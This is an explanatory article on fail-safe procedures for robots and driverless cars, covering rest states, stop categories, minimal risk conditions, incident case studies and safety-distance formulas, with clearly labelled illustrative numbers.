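# Fail-safe procedures for robots: rest states, anomaly detection, recovery and powering down

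## What a fail-safe procedure is

A fail-safe procedure is the series of steps an autonomous machine follows when something is wrong. The machine stops in a state where it can wait without endangering anyone, tries to restore what it needs for its task, and switches off if the attempt fails or makes matters worse. Engineers build such procedures into factory arms, driverless taxis and spacecraft. The procedures differ mostly in which state is safe for the machine to wait in.

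In this hypothetical example, a wheeled warehouse robot with one arm is carrying a 20 kg bin down an aisle at 1.5 metres per second. It is two in the morning, and the aisle has been closed to staff since ten. An electrician who came in by a side door without telling the control room is standing six metres ahead.

1. **Detect the anomaly.** The laser scanner returns a person-sized shape where the robot's map has empty floor. A runtime monitor, a component that watches the robot while it works, signals that something looks wrong. The monitor may be a fixed rule or a learned model, and it need not identify the cause.
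2. **Go to a rest state.** The robot brakes, halts two metres short of the electrician and holds the bin close to its body. A rest state is a condition the robot can reach and hold in which the risk to people is acceptable while it waits. Standards often call it a safe state, and the nearest equivalent for a driverless car is the minimal risk condition.
3. **Attempt recovery.** The robot sounds a tone, waits thirty seconds and scans again. If the aisle is clear it goes on slowly; if not, it tries to back out and take another route. It has three attempts, its retry budget.
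4. **Power down.** While the robot backs away, the motor current climbs but the wheels do not turn. Something has caught under the chassis, which is a new anomaly, and more torque could make it worse. The robot lowers the bin to the floor, sets its brakes, cuts power to its motors and leaves a message for a human.

Engineers use the term escalation for a move to a more restrictive rung of this ladder. The robot goes to rest before anyone or anything identifies the shape in the aisle. If it kept moving at 1.5 metres per second, it would travel three of the six metres during two seconds of analysis.

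### Fault, failure, hazard and anomaly

Nothing on the warehouse robot was broken when it encountered the electrician, but people would still say that something had "gone wrong". That phrase covers at least four different things.

A fault is a defect in hardware or software that may lead the robot to fail. A failure occurs when the robot stops doing what it is meant to do. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, place an error between the two. An error is a part of the system's internal state that has gone wrong and may lead to a failure. Many errors never affect the system's outward behavior, and a fault that has not yet caused an error is called "dormant". A hazard is a possible source of harm, whether or not anything in the robot is broken. An anomaly is an observation that departs from what the robot's designers expected or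 what its training led it to expect.

Each of the four can turn up alone, as these further invented cases from the same warehouse show.

| Event | Fault | Failure | Hazard | Anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The calendar code has a bug that only 29 February will trigger | yes | no | no | no |
| The robot delivers a bin on time to a packing bench that closed at ten, because nobody put closing hours in its instructions | no | yes | no | no |
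| By day, the arm swings a bin past a worker who is supposed to be there | no | no | yes | no |
| A foil balloon drifts through the scanner's beam | no | no | no | yes |
| The electrician stands in the closed aisle | no | no | yes | yes |

The packing-bench row shows a failure without a fault only if "fault" means a defect in the machine. Avižienis and colleagues agree that a service can fail because its specification was inadequate, but they call whatever caused the error a fault. On their usage, the missing closing hours are a fault too, and every failure involves one. The narrower meaning is more useful for a warehouse robot, because a self-test can find a worn motor but not a requirement missing from the specification.

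The last row matters most for safety. A robot that stopped only when it detected a fault would have kept driving towards the electrician, because it was passing every self-test.

### Fail-safe, fail-operational and fail-silent

Engineers use these three labels loosely. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, list some twenty publications on automated driving that use such terms with no definition at all, and the definitions they did find overlap. Their own scheme asks whether a system with a given combination of faults, *f*, is in a safe state, and whether it still does its job. They write the answer as a number:

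- *o(f)* = 1 if the system is in a safe state and provides its specified function;
- *o(f)* = 0 if it is in a safe state but has ceased to provide the function;
- *o(f)* = −1 otherwise.

A system with *o(f)* = 0 is fail-safe for that combination of faults, provided it got there by moving to a well-defined condition. A system with *o(f)* = −1 is fail-unsafe. Where *o(f)* = 1, Stolte and colleagues call the system fail-operational if its available performance is at least as good as the nominal performance of a fault-free system, and fail-degraded if it is worse. Other writers are less strict. The computer scientist Hermann Kopetz, whom they cite, counts a system as fail-operational if it keeps up even a minimal level of service. This wider sense is more useful for robots, because they usually need to keep working after a failure when stopping would be dangerous, and a slow robot can meet that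 need as well as a fast one.

A fail-silent component produces no output once it has failed. Suppose the warehouse robot carries two laser scanners. One fails and stops sending data instead of sending false distances, so that scanner is fail-silent. The robot continues at half speed using the other scanner, which makes it fail-operational for the loss of one scanner. If the second scanner also fails, the robot halts, which makes it fail-safe for the loss of both.

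A part can fail silently and still make the whole system unsafe. If the motor that closes the gripper goes limp, it is silent, but the bin falls. Stolte and colleagues describe a similar case in a car with electronic steering and two steering motors. When one motor develops a fault and stops producing torque, that motor has failed safe, but the car can still steer only if the other motor is strong enough. They leave "fail-silent" out of their scheme, partly because sudden silence from a system that should always be active also conveys information.

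Each of these labels applies to a machine only for particular combinations of faults, so a claim that a robot is fail-safe is incomplete unless it states which faults are covered. A robot with twenty distinct possible faults (again an invented number) has 2²⁰, or about a million, sets of faults that could be present together. Engineers often assume that only one fault occurs at a time, which cuts the list to twenty but leaves the other combinations uncovered. According to Stolte and colleagues, a single uncovered combination within the assumed range invalidates the label for the whole system.

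The scheme also doesn't cover the electrician, because a stranger in a closed aisle is not a fault. It classifies responses to faults, and it assumes that the designers specified the system sufficiently and took full account of its technical limits. The definition of a safe state is broader. It covers any state in which the system "does not pose an unreasonable risk", whatever caused the system to enter it. A fail-safe procedure for a robot needs to be equally broad, so that anomalies as well as faults can trigger it.

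### Protective stops and emergency stops

The robot's halt in front of the electrician was a protective stop, which a safety function triggers automatically, for example when a person comes too near. If the robot had kept coming and the electrician had hit the red button on its side, that would have been an emergency stop, which a person triggers to avert or reduce an emergency. ISO's international standard for industrial robots, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), treats protective, emergency and normal stops as three separate functions. A stop's category determines how abruptly it removes power.

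Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* requires every robot system to have a protective stop and an independent emergency stop. OSHA's *Industrial Robots and Robot System Safety*, an older chapter of the US workplace safety regulator's technical manual, defines an emergency stop as a circuit of hardware components that overrides all other robot controls and removes drive power. Independence matters because people press the emergency stop button when the automatic protection has missed something, and a button that relied on the same sensors and software could fail along with them. The button also works only if someone is there who knows how to use it, which may not be the case at night.

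### From the air brake to the cage

The idea of failing safe is much older than robots. In a nineteenth-century railway air brake, air pressure in a pipe along the train holds the brakes off. If the pipe splits or a carriage comes uncoupled, the pressure escapes and air from a reservoir on each carriage forces the brakes on. Emergency stops commonly work in a similar way. Current flows through the button's circuit all the time, so a cut wire has the same effect as a pressed button. Neither system needs a sensor to find the defect or a computer to choose a response. But this principle protects people only when something breaks. It doesn't stop an intact machine from moving, exactly as programmed, into someone standing in its way.

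In January 1979, a machine that was still powered killed Robert Williams, aged 25, at Ford's casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. The five-storey machine used one-ton carts with mechanical arms to fetch castings from storage racks. According to *Family of robot victim wins suit* (1983), a news agency report in The Michigan Daily, the machine had been giving workers apparently wrong counts of the parts on its shelves. Williams was asked to get parts by hand, and after he climbed into the racks, the arm of a cart hit him in the head. The Michigan Court of Appeals wrote in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987) that Williams instead went in to investigate a malfunction, and that a transfer vehicle struck him from behind and crushed him. A jury awarded his family $10 million against the manufacturer, Litton, which later settled for less without admitting negligence. Litton alleged that Ford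 had let Williams enter while the lockout, which keeps the machine from running with someone inside, was off.

In the accident, people skipped one of the four steps. They noticed an anomaly, the wrong counts, and began a recovery by sending a man to do the job by hand, without first bringing the machine to a rest state.

The usual response to such deaths was the interlocked cage, a fence that stops the robot when someone opens the gate. Two later deaths showed its limits. In 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Japanese plant, went in to fix a robot that had such a fence. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) recounts that Urada climbed over the fence instead of opening it and accidentally started the robot, and that his colleagues did not know how to switch it off. In July 1984 an American die-casting operator, who had finished a one-week robotics course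 three weeks earlier, got past a safety rail, apparently to clear scrap metal from the floor, and the back end of the robot pinned him against a steel pole. The entry point in the rail had an interlock, but nothing else in the system could detect a person.

That death, not Williams's, prompted *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984), an alert from NIOSH, the US government's institute for research on workplace safety. It recommended fences with interlocked gates and, as a second layer, sensors (in the floor, for instance, or a curtain of light beams) to halt the robot if someone got past the fence without opening a gate. It also told supervisors to let nobody into a robot's working area until the robot was on hold, powered down or running at reduced speed.

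All three men went in to fix a problem, whether a wrong count, a broken robot or scrap on the floor. OSHA cites Swedish and Japanese studies in which many robot accidents also happened outside normal running, during programming, maintenance, repair, testing or adjustment.

### Robots without cages

With a cage, a safety system can check whether the gate is open, which is easier than detecting whether a person is near the robot. The warehouse robot has no gate. The current version of OSHA's chapter, *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, describes mobile industrial robots that find their own way through a workplace and can carry an arm from one job to the next. These robots can drive into a worker much as a vehicle can. Fencing in a humanoid would defeat its purpose, which is to work in rooms and corridors laid out for people.

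The main standard for factory robots only partly covers this subject. A table in the European edition, CEN's *Robotics* (2025), compares the standard's clauses with the EU's legal requirements for machinery, and it marks the requirements for hazards due to mobility as "Not covered". ISO also excludes consumer products, and service robots in places the public can access. Other standards may fill these gaps, but a maker cannot use this one alone to prove that a robot arm on wheels is safe around people.

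Learned controllers also remove the predictability that the cage relied on. A conventional factory robot repeats a taught path, so its movements are predictable as long as the workpiece and surroundings stay the same. A controller trained on data can usefully produce new movements for new scenes, but Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) warn in *Physical AI*, a survey of the field, that a skill learned under one set of conditions may fail when the task, the environment or the robot's body changes. They give the example of a gripper that closes on a cup without securing it. The robot's estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grasp may have been unsuitable, or the movement may have come too late, and the missed grasp alone does not show which. A failure can also leave the robot unable to continue its original plan. Gao and colleagues call for "recovery, safe termination,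 or assistance" in such cases, and the robot may have to start one of these before anyone knows whether there was a fault or what it was.

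## Rest states and what makes them safe

When the warehouse robot halted two metres from the electrician, it could simply stand there. It was on wheels on a level floor, so it could not fall over, and nobody drives down that aisle at speed. A drone that stops its motors falls, and traffic may run into a car that stops in a motorway lane. Whether a condition counts as a rest state therefore depends on the machine, its surroundings and what has already gone wrong. It has to meet four requirements:

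1. The robot can reach it from its present situation, using only the parts that still work, and without unacceptable risk on the way.
2. The robot can hold it for as long as the wait may last.
3. The risk to people is acceptable throughout the wait. This includes people at a distance who need the space that the robot is blocking.
4. The robot, or whoever comes to fetch it, can leave it again without putting anyone in danger.

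A machine can meet some of these and fail others. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo's driverless taxis got stuck in traffic after the fireworks in San Francisco's Presidio, and some ran out of power. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) mentions no injuries, but some cars had to be towed. A car with a flat battery can stay where it is indefinitely, but it can't move aside for a fire engine. A charged car can get stuck too. In the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, some robotaxis stayed put for longer than usual, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A commentator at Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, speculated that they may have lost the wireless link to the remote staff who help them get moving again.

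### Holding a state: controlled invariant sets

Control engineers have an exact way to express the requirement that a robot can hold a state. Let *x* stand for everything about the robot that matters for safety at one moment, such as its position, its speed, its grip on the bin and the charge in its battery. Let *u* be a command from the set *U* of commands the robot can still carry out, and let *w* be a disturbance, such as a push, from the set *W* that the designers have allowed for. The robot's state a moment later is

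*x*⁺ = *f*(*x*, *u*, *w*)

A set of states *S* is controlled invariant if, for every *x* in *S*, there is a *u* in *U* such that *f*(*x*, *u*, *w*) is in *S* for every *w* in *W*.

In words, once the robot is inside the set, some available command keeps it inside, whichever of the expected disturbances comes next. The new state is also in the set, so the same argument applies at every later step. A single command has to work against every expected disturbance, because the controller must act before the next disturbance is known.

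Suppose, for illustration, that the warehouse robot and its bin weigh 200 kg and its brakes can resist a force of 400 newtons. On a 2° slope, gravity pulls the robot downhill with about 70 newtons. If someone leans on it with another 200 newtons, the brakes still hold, so standing still there is an invariant set. On a 10° ramp, gravity alone pulls with about 340 newtons. The robot could still stop there, but the same person leaning on it would start it rolling, so standing still on the ramp is not an invariant set.

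The set *U* shrinks when something breaks. A robot that has lost power to its motors has no motor commands left, so it must hold its position through friction, a spring-loaded brake or gravity. A rest state for a working robot may therefore not be one after a fault.

Taken strictly, the definition also rules out any state that the robot holds by using battery power, because the charge is part of *x* and keeps falling. Engineers can instead require only that the robot be able to stay in the set for a stated time, long enough for help to arrive or for the robot to move somewhere it can wait longer.

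Invariance does not make a state safe. A car parked across a railway line with its brakes on is in an invariant state, but a train could hit it.

### Stop categories and drive functions

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the power. Each category has a matching safety function in the drive, the electronics that supply power to the motor.

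| Stop category | What happens | Drive function | What holds the machine afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The motors lose power at once | Safe torque off (STO) | Brakes, friction or gravity |
| 1 | The motors slow the machine under control, then lose power | Safe stop 1 (SS1) | Brakes, friction or gravity |
| 2 | The motors slow the machine under control and keep their power | Safe stop 2 (SS2) | The motors, while the drive checks for movement |

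Safe torque off cuts the power that lets the motor drive the robot, but it doesn't brake the robot. If the warehouse robot had no mechanical brakes and friction slowed it by 0.15 metres per second squared, it would coast for *v*²/2*a* = 7.5 metres from a speed of 1.5 metres per second. The electrician was standing six metres away. If the motors instead slowed it at 1 metre per second squared before losing power, as in a category 1 stop, it would need 1.1 metres. To prevent coasting, machines that rely on a category 0 stop usually have brakes that close when the power goes. Safe torque off also doesn't make the wiring safe to touch, since parts of the drive may still be live.

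Safe stop 1 ends in safe torque off, either after a fixed delay or once the motor has slowed enough. Some drives also monitor the slowdown and cut the torque early if the motor isn't following the planned curve. Safe stop 2 ends in a monitored standstill, with the motors holding the position. If the machine drifts out of a small permitted window, the drive escalates to a more drastic stop, usually by cutting the torque.

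After a category 0 or 1 stop, the machine has to stay in place without help from its motors. After a category 2 stop, the motors can hold it in place. This makes it easy to resume work, but the machine is guaranteed to stay in place only while the power, position sensor and drive keep working. The standard therefore does not accept category 2 for an emergency stop.

### Arms, legs, rotors and solar panels

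An industrial arm holding a heavy part at full stretch needs torque to keep still. A 20 kg part one metre from the shoulder joint loads that joint with about 200 newton-metres, not counting the weight of the arm. If the drive cuts the torque and the brakes take a tenth of a second to close, a part in free fall drops about five centimetres and is moving at roughly one metre per second when they grip. With a category 1 stop, the motors can carry the load until the brakes have closed. The gripper also has to keep its hold when the power fails, and a spring can hold it shut.

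Locked brakes can also do harm. The robot that killed the die-casting operator in 1984 pinned him against a steel pole, and an arm that locks in that position keeps pressing on the person. A braked arm is safely at rest only if people nearby can release the brakes or push the arm away by hand, and releasing the brakes must not drop the load on the person they are trying to free.

#### A biped in mid-stride

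A walking robot is falling for part of every step and catches itself with the next one. The simplest standard model treats it as a single mass at a constant height *z* on weightless legs. If *x* is now the horizontal position of that mass, *p* the point under the foot where the ground pushes back, and *g* the acceleration due to gravity, then the mass accelerates away from *p*:

*x*″ = (*g*/*z*)(*x* − *p*)

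Whether the robot can stop depends on a combination of its position and its speed *v*, which roboticists call the capture point:

*ξ* = *x* + *v*√(*z*/*g*)

The capture point *ξ* moves at the rate *ξ*′ = √(*g*/*z*)(*ξ* − *p*). If it lies under the foot, the ankle motors can move the center of pressure *p* to *ξ*. The capture point then stays still, and the body comes to rest above it. The states with the capture point under the foot therefore form a controlled invariant set. If the capture point lies beyond the toes, *p* cannot reach it, so it moves farther from the foot and the robot falls unless it takes another step.

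In an invented but plausible example, a walking robot's centre of mass is 0.9 metres high and passes directly over the ankle at 1 metre per second. The capture point is then about 30 centimetres ahead of the ankle. If the foot extends only 15 centimetres in front of the ankle, the robot can't stop on that foot, and the safest response to a "stop" command is to take at least one more step. Cutting the power at that moment would make the robot fall. Even when standing still, the robot stays up only because its motors keep correcting its balance.

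Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit 5 has a graded response in which it can avoid, stop or sit. Avoiding is not a rest state, because the robot is still moving. A standing stop is a rest state as long as the balance control works, much like a category 2 stop. Sitting lowers the body, so the robot has less far to fall, and if the seated posture supports itself, the robot no longer needs its motors to hold it. However, sitting down takes time, and the robot has to stand up again afterwards, possibly with people close by. A graded response makes sense for a biped because its most stable posture is also the slowest to reach.

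#### A drone in the air

A category 0 stop would make a drone crash. From a height of 30 metres, it would hit the ground after about two and a half seconds at nearly 90 kilometres per hour. Hovering is a better response, but only while the battery lasts. If the battery allows 20 minutes of hovering and a careful descent takes two (again invented figures), the drone can wait at most 18 minutes before it must start down. It can rest indefinitely only on the ground, and it can land safely only where nobody is underneath. A drone over a packed stadium may therefore have no rest state within reach. Planning the route so that a clear landing place is always close enough avoids this problem.

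#### A spacecraft in sunlight

Engineers call a spacecraft's rest state safe mode. The onboard computer switches off the instruments and anything else the craft can do without, keeps the solar panels turned towards the Sun, and waits for instructions from Earth. There is usually nobody nearby to hurt, so safe mode is designed to protect the spacecraft itself.

A flat panel tilted away from the Sun by an angle *θ* delivers its full power multiplied by cos *θ*. If the panels give 1,000 watts when they face the Sun and safe mode uses 400, the craft can tilt by up to about 66° before it starts to drain its batteries. Small forces, such as the pressure of sunlight, keep turning the craft, so part of the steering system must keep working to hold it in its rest state. Some designs spin around the axis that faces the Sun, which keeps that axis steady with very little control. But for a craft travelling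 around the Sun with the Earth, the direction of the Sun shifts by about one degree a day. With a 66° margin, a spinning craft that started out facing the Sun directly would need a correction after a little over two months. Safe mode is therefore fail-operational for power and pointing, although the mission has stopped.

### The minimal risk condition

The engineering society SAE International defines a rest state for road vehicles in SAE J3016, its classification of driving automation. This state, the minimal risk condition, is a "stable, stopped condition" that a user or the automated driving system may bring the vehicle to in order to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip can't or shouldn't continue.

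This is weaker than the definition of a rest state in two ways. It covers only the risk of a crash, so a car blocking an ambulance can satisfy it. It also requires a reduction in risk without setting a limit on the risk that remains. Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, has objected that "minimal" does not mean acceptable. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) note in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* that Stolte and colleagues also distinguish a minimal risk condition from a safe state, because the risk in a minimal risk condition can be above the accepted threshold.

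Let *R*(*s*) be the risk of waiting in state *s*, and let *R*\* be the highest risk that society accepts. A vehicle seeking a minimal risk condition looks for the reachable state with the smallest *R*(*s*), whereas a rest state must satisfy *R*(*s*) ≤ *R*\*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hard shoulder has a risk of 1, a live motorway lane has a risk of 40, and the acceptable limit is 5. On most of the motorway the car can reach the shoulder, which meets both definitions. On a long bridge without a shoulder, the car can only stop in the lane, which is then the minimal risk condition but not a rest state, because its risk is eight times the limit.

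Once the car has failed on the bridge, every available option is bad, so the problem has to be addressed in advance. Brettin and colleagues propose that a vehicle that a remote operator drives or advises may operate only where it can reach an adequate minimal risk condition. Under that rule, the car stays off the bridge unless it is fail-operational for that stretch of road, meaning it can get across with a failed part.

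The bridge example scores the lane as a single number, but the risk of waiting there grows over time. Suppose 1,500 vehicles an hour come up behind the stopped car and one driver in 100,000 fails to avoid it. The chance of a collision is about 0.25% after ten minutes and 1.5% after an hour. Stopping in a motorway lane might be tolerable for the seconds it takes to restart a computer but unacceptable for the time it takes a tow truck to arrive. According to Brettin and colleagues, SAE J3016 gives stopping in lane as an example of a "failure mitigation strategy", which it distinguishes from reaching a minimal risk condition.

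Coming to a stop can also be dangerous. In earlier work, several of the same researchers simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the following driver reacted, and concluded that, under their assumptions, straight-line braking can count as unsafe.

Simple mechanics shows why. If both vehicles are travelling at speed *v*, the car in front brakes at *a*₁, and the driver behind reacts after *τ* seconds and brakes at *a*₂, then the gap needed for both to stop without touching is

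*vτ* + *v*²/2*a*₂ − *v*²/2*a*₁

The harder a car brakes, the more clear road it needs behind it. If two cars are travelling at 50 kilometres per hour, and the follower reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the car in front needs about 25 metres behind it when it brakes at 8 metres per second squared and 13 when it brakes at 4. These inputs are illustrative and do not come from the simulation. A car that always brakes as hard as it can protects whatever is in front of it but increases the risk to whoever is behind. Brettin and colleagues therefore do not call a maneuver "minimal risk" if the vehicle stops without analysing its surroundings, even if the stop happens to end well, since any maneuver might.

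### On the trolley tracks in San Diego

On 17 November 2026 a driverless Waymo taxi got stranded on trolley tracks at a crossing near the County Center/Little Italy station in downtown San Diego. The crossing gates came down and the warning lights flashed, and the car then reversed through the lowered gate arm to get clear of the tracks. The arm was damaged, and there is no report of a train hitting the car. These details come from The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents. The entry is based on three press reports, with no regulator or court documents, and gives no cause for the stop. Murga (2026), in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*, a report for the San Diego public broadcaster KPBS, confirms an incident at a trolley station, after which local transport officials called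 for more say over how driverless vehicles operate.

The car could stand still on the tracks without difficulty, but a train could hit it there. That risk was low just after one train had passed and extreme as the next approached. A controller that treats being stationary as safe whenever it is in doubt would have no reason to move. Reversing through the barrier was probably the better choice, since a broken gate arm is far less serious than a collision with a train. A strict rule against driving through lowered barriers would have kept the car on the tracks.

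Designers can rule out railway crossings in advance as places for the car to wait, and keep it from entering one until there is room for it on the far side. Human drivers are supposed to follow the same rule. The rule doesn't help if the car breaks down halfway across, so the car also needs a way to get off the tracks when some of its systems have failed.

At least two other cases besides San Diego were reported that year. On 7 January 2026, a Waymo taxi reportedly drove onto light-rail tracks in Phoenix and stopped as a train approached, and its passenger got out. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1541*, the car then continued along the tracks near another train, without a collision or an injury. BGR's *Waymo Driverless Taxi Narrowly Avoids Disaster At Railroad Crossing* describes another Waymo taxi that stopped beside the tracks on 7 March; Motor1, a car-news site, places it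 in Austin, Texas, between the rails and the crossing arm. Moving off did not end the danger in Phoenix because the car stayed on the railway. A vehicle stopped on tracks therefore needs a route that takes it off them, as well as permission to move.

### Stops that endangered other people

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public accounts of this kind of trouble and argues that the minimal risk condition assumes the surroundings can adapt to a stationary vehicle. Ordinary traffic can often wait or steer around it, but an ambulance crew may not have the time.

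Their table of "AV stopping incidents" has eleven rows, and seven of them describe a vehicle that stopped or got in the way:

- Driverless cars in California stopped suddenly, impeding traffic and causing accidents.
- One blocked emergency vehicles on their way to a mass shooting.
- San Francisco's transport agency reported repeated unplanned stops in travel lanes, which held up buses, light rail and streetcars.
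- About ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and could not clear the road.
- Several cars in Austin pulled over because of severe weather and partly blocked traffic, including a ramp.
- A food-delivery robot blocked a fire truck in Hollywood.
- A robotaxi in Austin stopped in the road near the scene of a fatal shooting in 2026 and obstructed an ambulance.

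In the last of these, Motor1 reports, a police officer eventually got into the car and drove it to a nearby garage. Three people died in the shooting and 14 went to hospital. Tandon and colleagues do not say how long the car delayed the ambulance or whether this affected any patient.

A definition of a safe rest state written for one robot can miss the effect of many robots stopping together, as in the North Beach row. A single car stopped in a side street may be a tolerable nuisance, but ten in the same few streets can close off a neighbourhood, even though each is in the same condition as the single car. Cars in a fleet share software and often a network, so one defect can stop many of them at once. Any assessment of a rest state's risk therefore has to consider how many other machines may be in that state at the same time.

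The other four rows are about cars moving, not stopping. In one, police pulled over a car that was driving at night without headlights, and it moved forward briefly after the officer walked away. In another, cars drove through emergency scenes into downed wires. In a third, a car drove away from police officers. The fourth is the crash in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, where the car's movement caused the harm. These rows support criticism of how driverless cars deal with people and emergencies, but they are not evidence against stopping.

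The sources also call for caution. Five of the eleven rows rest on a single California State Assembly committee hearing in April 2024. The row labelled "California Court Case" cites San Francisco's application for a rehearing of the decision that let Cruise expand its service, so the account comes from one side of a dispute. Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that their table is a small sample and that companies and public bodies report incidents inconsistently and through separate systems. They still hope it is a "representative sample" of the problems driverless cars have in dealing with people, but news reports and hearings can't provide one, because they cover the robotaxi that blocks an ambulance and not the one that stops for a confusing shape and drives on a minute later. The table also doesn't count trips or stops that went well, so readers can't use it to work out how often stopping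 does harm, or whether the cars would have done more harm by driving on. It does establish that a car can come to a controlled stop, hit nobody, and still put people at risk, since a few well-documented cases are enough to show that this happens.

#### The proposed remedy

Tandon and colleagues want driverless cars to respond to the people around them instead of only stopping. A car would recognise a police officer's gestures, follow a spoken instruction such as "pull over at the curb", and get help from remote staff when it is stuck. One gesture-recognition system they cite recognised traffic controllers' gestures correctly almost 97% of the time, in about 0.6 seconds, though in controlled conditions and with a limited set of standard gestures. They note that nobody yet knows how well such systems work in smoke, in bad weather or when the view is blocked. They also want the car to estimate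 how likely it is that it has read a gesture correctly, and how likely it is that the person making it has the authority to direct traffic. Without the second estimate, anyone in a reflective vest could direct the car. The paper reviews these methods but does not test whether they would have prevented any of the incidents in its table.

A simpler fix might work for some of those incidents. For the Austin storm and North Beach, Tandon and colleagues suggest that the cars should pull over somewhere that doesn't block a lane or a ramp, which a car can do without understanding anyone's gestures.

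Remote help can be slow when many cars stop at once. Tandon and colleagues mention a team of 70 remote operators on duty at any one time. If 700 cars stopped together and each needed three minutes of attention (an invented case), the last would be under way again after half an hour. The connection can also fail while an operator is guiding a car through a place it cannot handle alone. In Brettin and colleagues' example, this happens at a construction site that the car's own driving system was not designed for. The operator can no longer steer, and the car may hit a worker or brake so hard that the vehicle behind runs into it. They propose allowing remote operation only where a dedicated on-board system can bring the car to an adequate minimal risk condition without the link.

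## Detecting people where none are expected

The warehouse robot stopped for the electrician because its scanner detected a shape where its map showed empty floor. The outcome was good, but an unexpected reading is an unreliable trigger for stopping, because a person in the path of a 200 kg robot is in danger even where people are expected.

Many anomaly detectors score an observation *x* by −log *p*(*x*), where a model trained on past observations gives the probability *p*(*x*). Suppose one scan in 100,000 from the closed aisle has shown a person. With natural logarithms, a scan showing the electrician scores about 11.5, well above an alarm threshold of 8 (all these numbers are invented). If electricians then take the same short cut every night and the model is retrained on its own logs, people may appear in one scan in 100. The score drops to 4.6 and no alarm sounds, although the electrician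 is in just as much danger. The robot therefore needs a separate person detector that can stop it whatever the anomaly score is.

Location still matters because a person found where nobody should be may need more protection. ISO wrote its industrial robot standard on the assumption that the people allowed near a robot are working adults, but someone in a closed aisle may be a visitor who doesn't know what the robot's warning tone means or where its emergency stop is. They may be running or lying hurt on the floor, and a second person may be out of sight behind a pallet. A robot that finds someone there has good reason to keep farther away than usual, alert the control room and wait for a human before it moves again. But location can only justify extra caution. If a site manager lets robots skip the check for people in closed aisles because nobody is supposed to be there, the people least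 prepared to look after themselves lose protection.

### Speed and separation monitoring

Once a robot can detect people, it needs a rule for how close is too close. Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows down as a person approaches and stops before the two can touch. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a typical arrangement for an arm. A laser scanner watches an inner protective field and an outer warning field around it. If *d* is the smallest measured distance between the person and the robot, and the two fields end at *d*₀ and *d*₁, the robot's normal speed is multiplied by

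- 0 if *d* is at most *d*₀;
- (*d* − *d*₀)/(*d*₁ − *d*₀) if *d* is between *d*₀ and *d*₁;
- 1 if *d* is *d*₁ or more.

With fields that end at 1.2 and 3 metres (invented distances), a person 2.1 metres away halves the robot's speed.

The protective field has to be large enough for the robot to stop in time. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016 on robots that share a workspace with people, gives the minimum as a sum of six terms, which *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) sets out:

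*S*ₚ = *S*ₕ + *S*ᵣ + *S*ₛ + *C* + *Z*_d + *Z*ᵣ

- *S*ₕ is how far the person travels while the robot reacts and stops.
- *S*ᵣ is how far the robot travels before it starts to brake.
- *S*ₛ is how far it travels while braking.
- *C* is an intrusion allowance, for the part of a body that can get past the edge of the field before the sensor responds.
- *Z*_d and *Z*ᵣ are the uncertainties in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

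The formula now has more force than it did in 2016. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the old and new texts and reports that ISO moved the formula into Annex L of ISO 10218-2:2025, the part of the robot standard that covers complete installations. The annex is normative, so anyone who claims to meet the standard has to follow it.

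If the person walks at a constant speed *v*ₕ and the robot brakes evenly from speed *v*ᵣ, the robot's average speed while braking is *v*ᵣ/2. With a reaction time *T*ᵣ and a stopping time *T*ₛ, the sum becomes

*S*ₚ = *v*ₕ(*T*ᵣ + *T*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*T*ᵣ + *v*ᵣ*T*ₛ/2 + *C* + *Z*_d + *Z*ᵣ

*LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* uses the same simplification. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) sets the person's speed, *v*ₕ, at 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk, when the robot doesn't measure it.

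The table compares an arm that stops in 0.3 seconds with a humanoid that needs 1.5 seconds to settle. Both move at 1 metre per second and react in 0.1 seconds, and the allowances come to 0.3 metres. All the inputs except the walking speed are illustrative.

| | Arm | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56 m |
| Robot's travel while reacting | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
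| Robot's travel while stopping | 0.15 m | 0.75 m |
| Allowances | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| **Protective distance** | **about 1.2 m** | **about 3.7 m** |

The humanoid needs three times as much room, and the person covers about three quarters of the extra distance while the robot settles. Driving it more slowly therefore helps only to a limited extent. At half the speed and with the same settling time, it would still need about 3.3 metres.

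The humanoid's figure is also less certain than the arm's. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) points out that its stopping time depends on the balance controller and on where the robot is in its stride, so engineers can put a limit on it only by measuring the worst case. A robot that has to finish a step also doesn't brake evenly. The one in the table would need about 4.5 metres to stop if it kept moving at full speed for the whole 1.5 seconds.

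Few workrooms have that much space to spare. Keeping a distance also suits humanoids less well than other mobile robots. Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of Agility Robotics, said at a 2025 trade show that other mobile robots stay safe by not touching things, whereas a humanoid's value lies in touching them (Tech Briefs, 2025).

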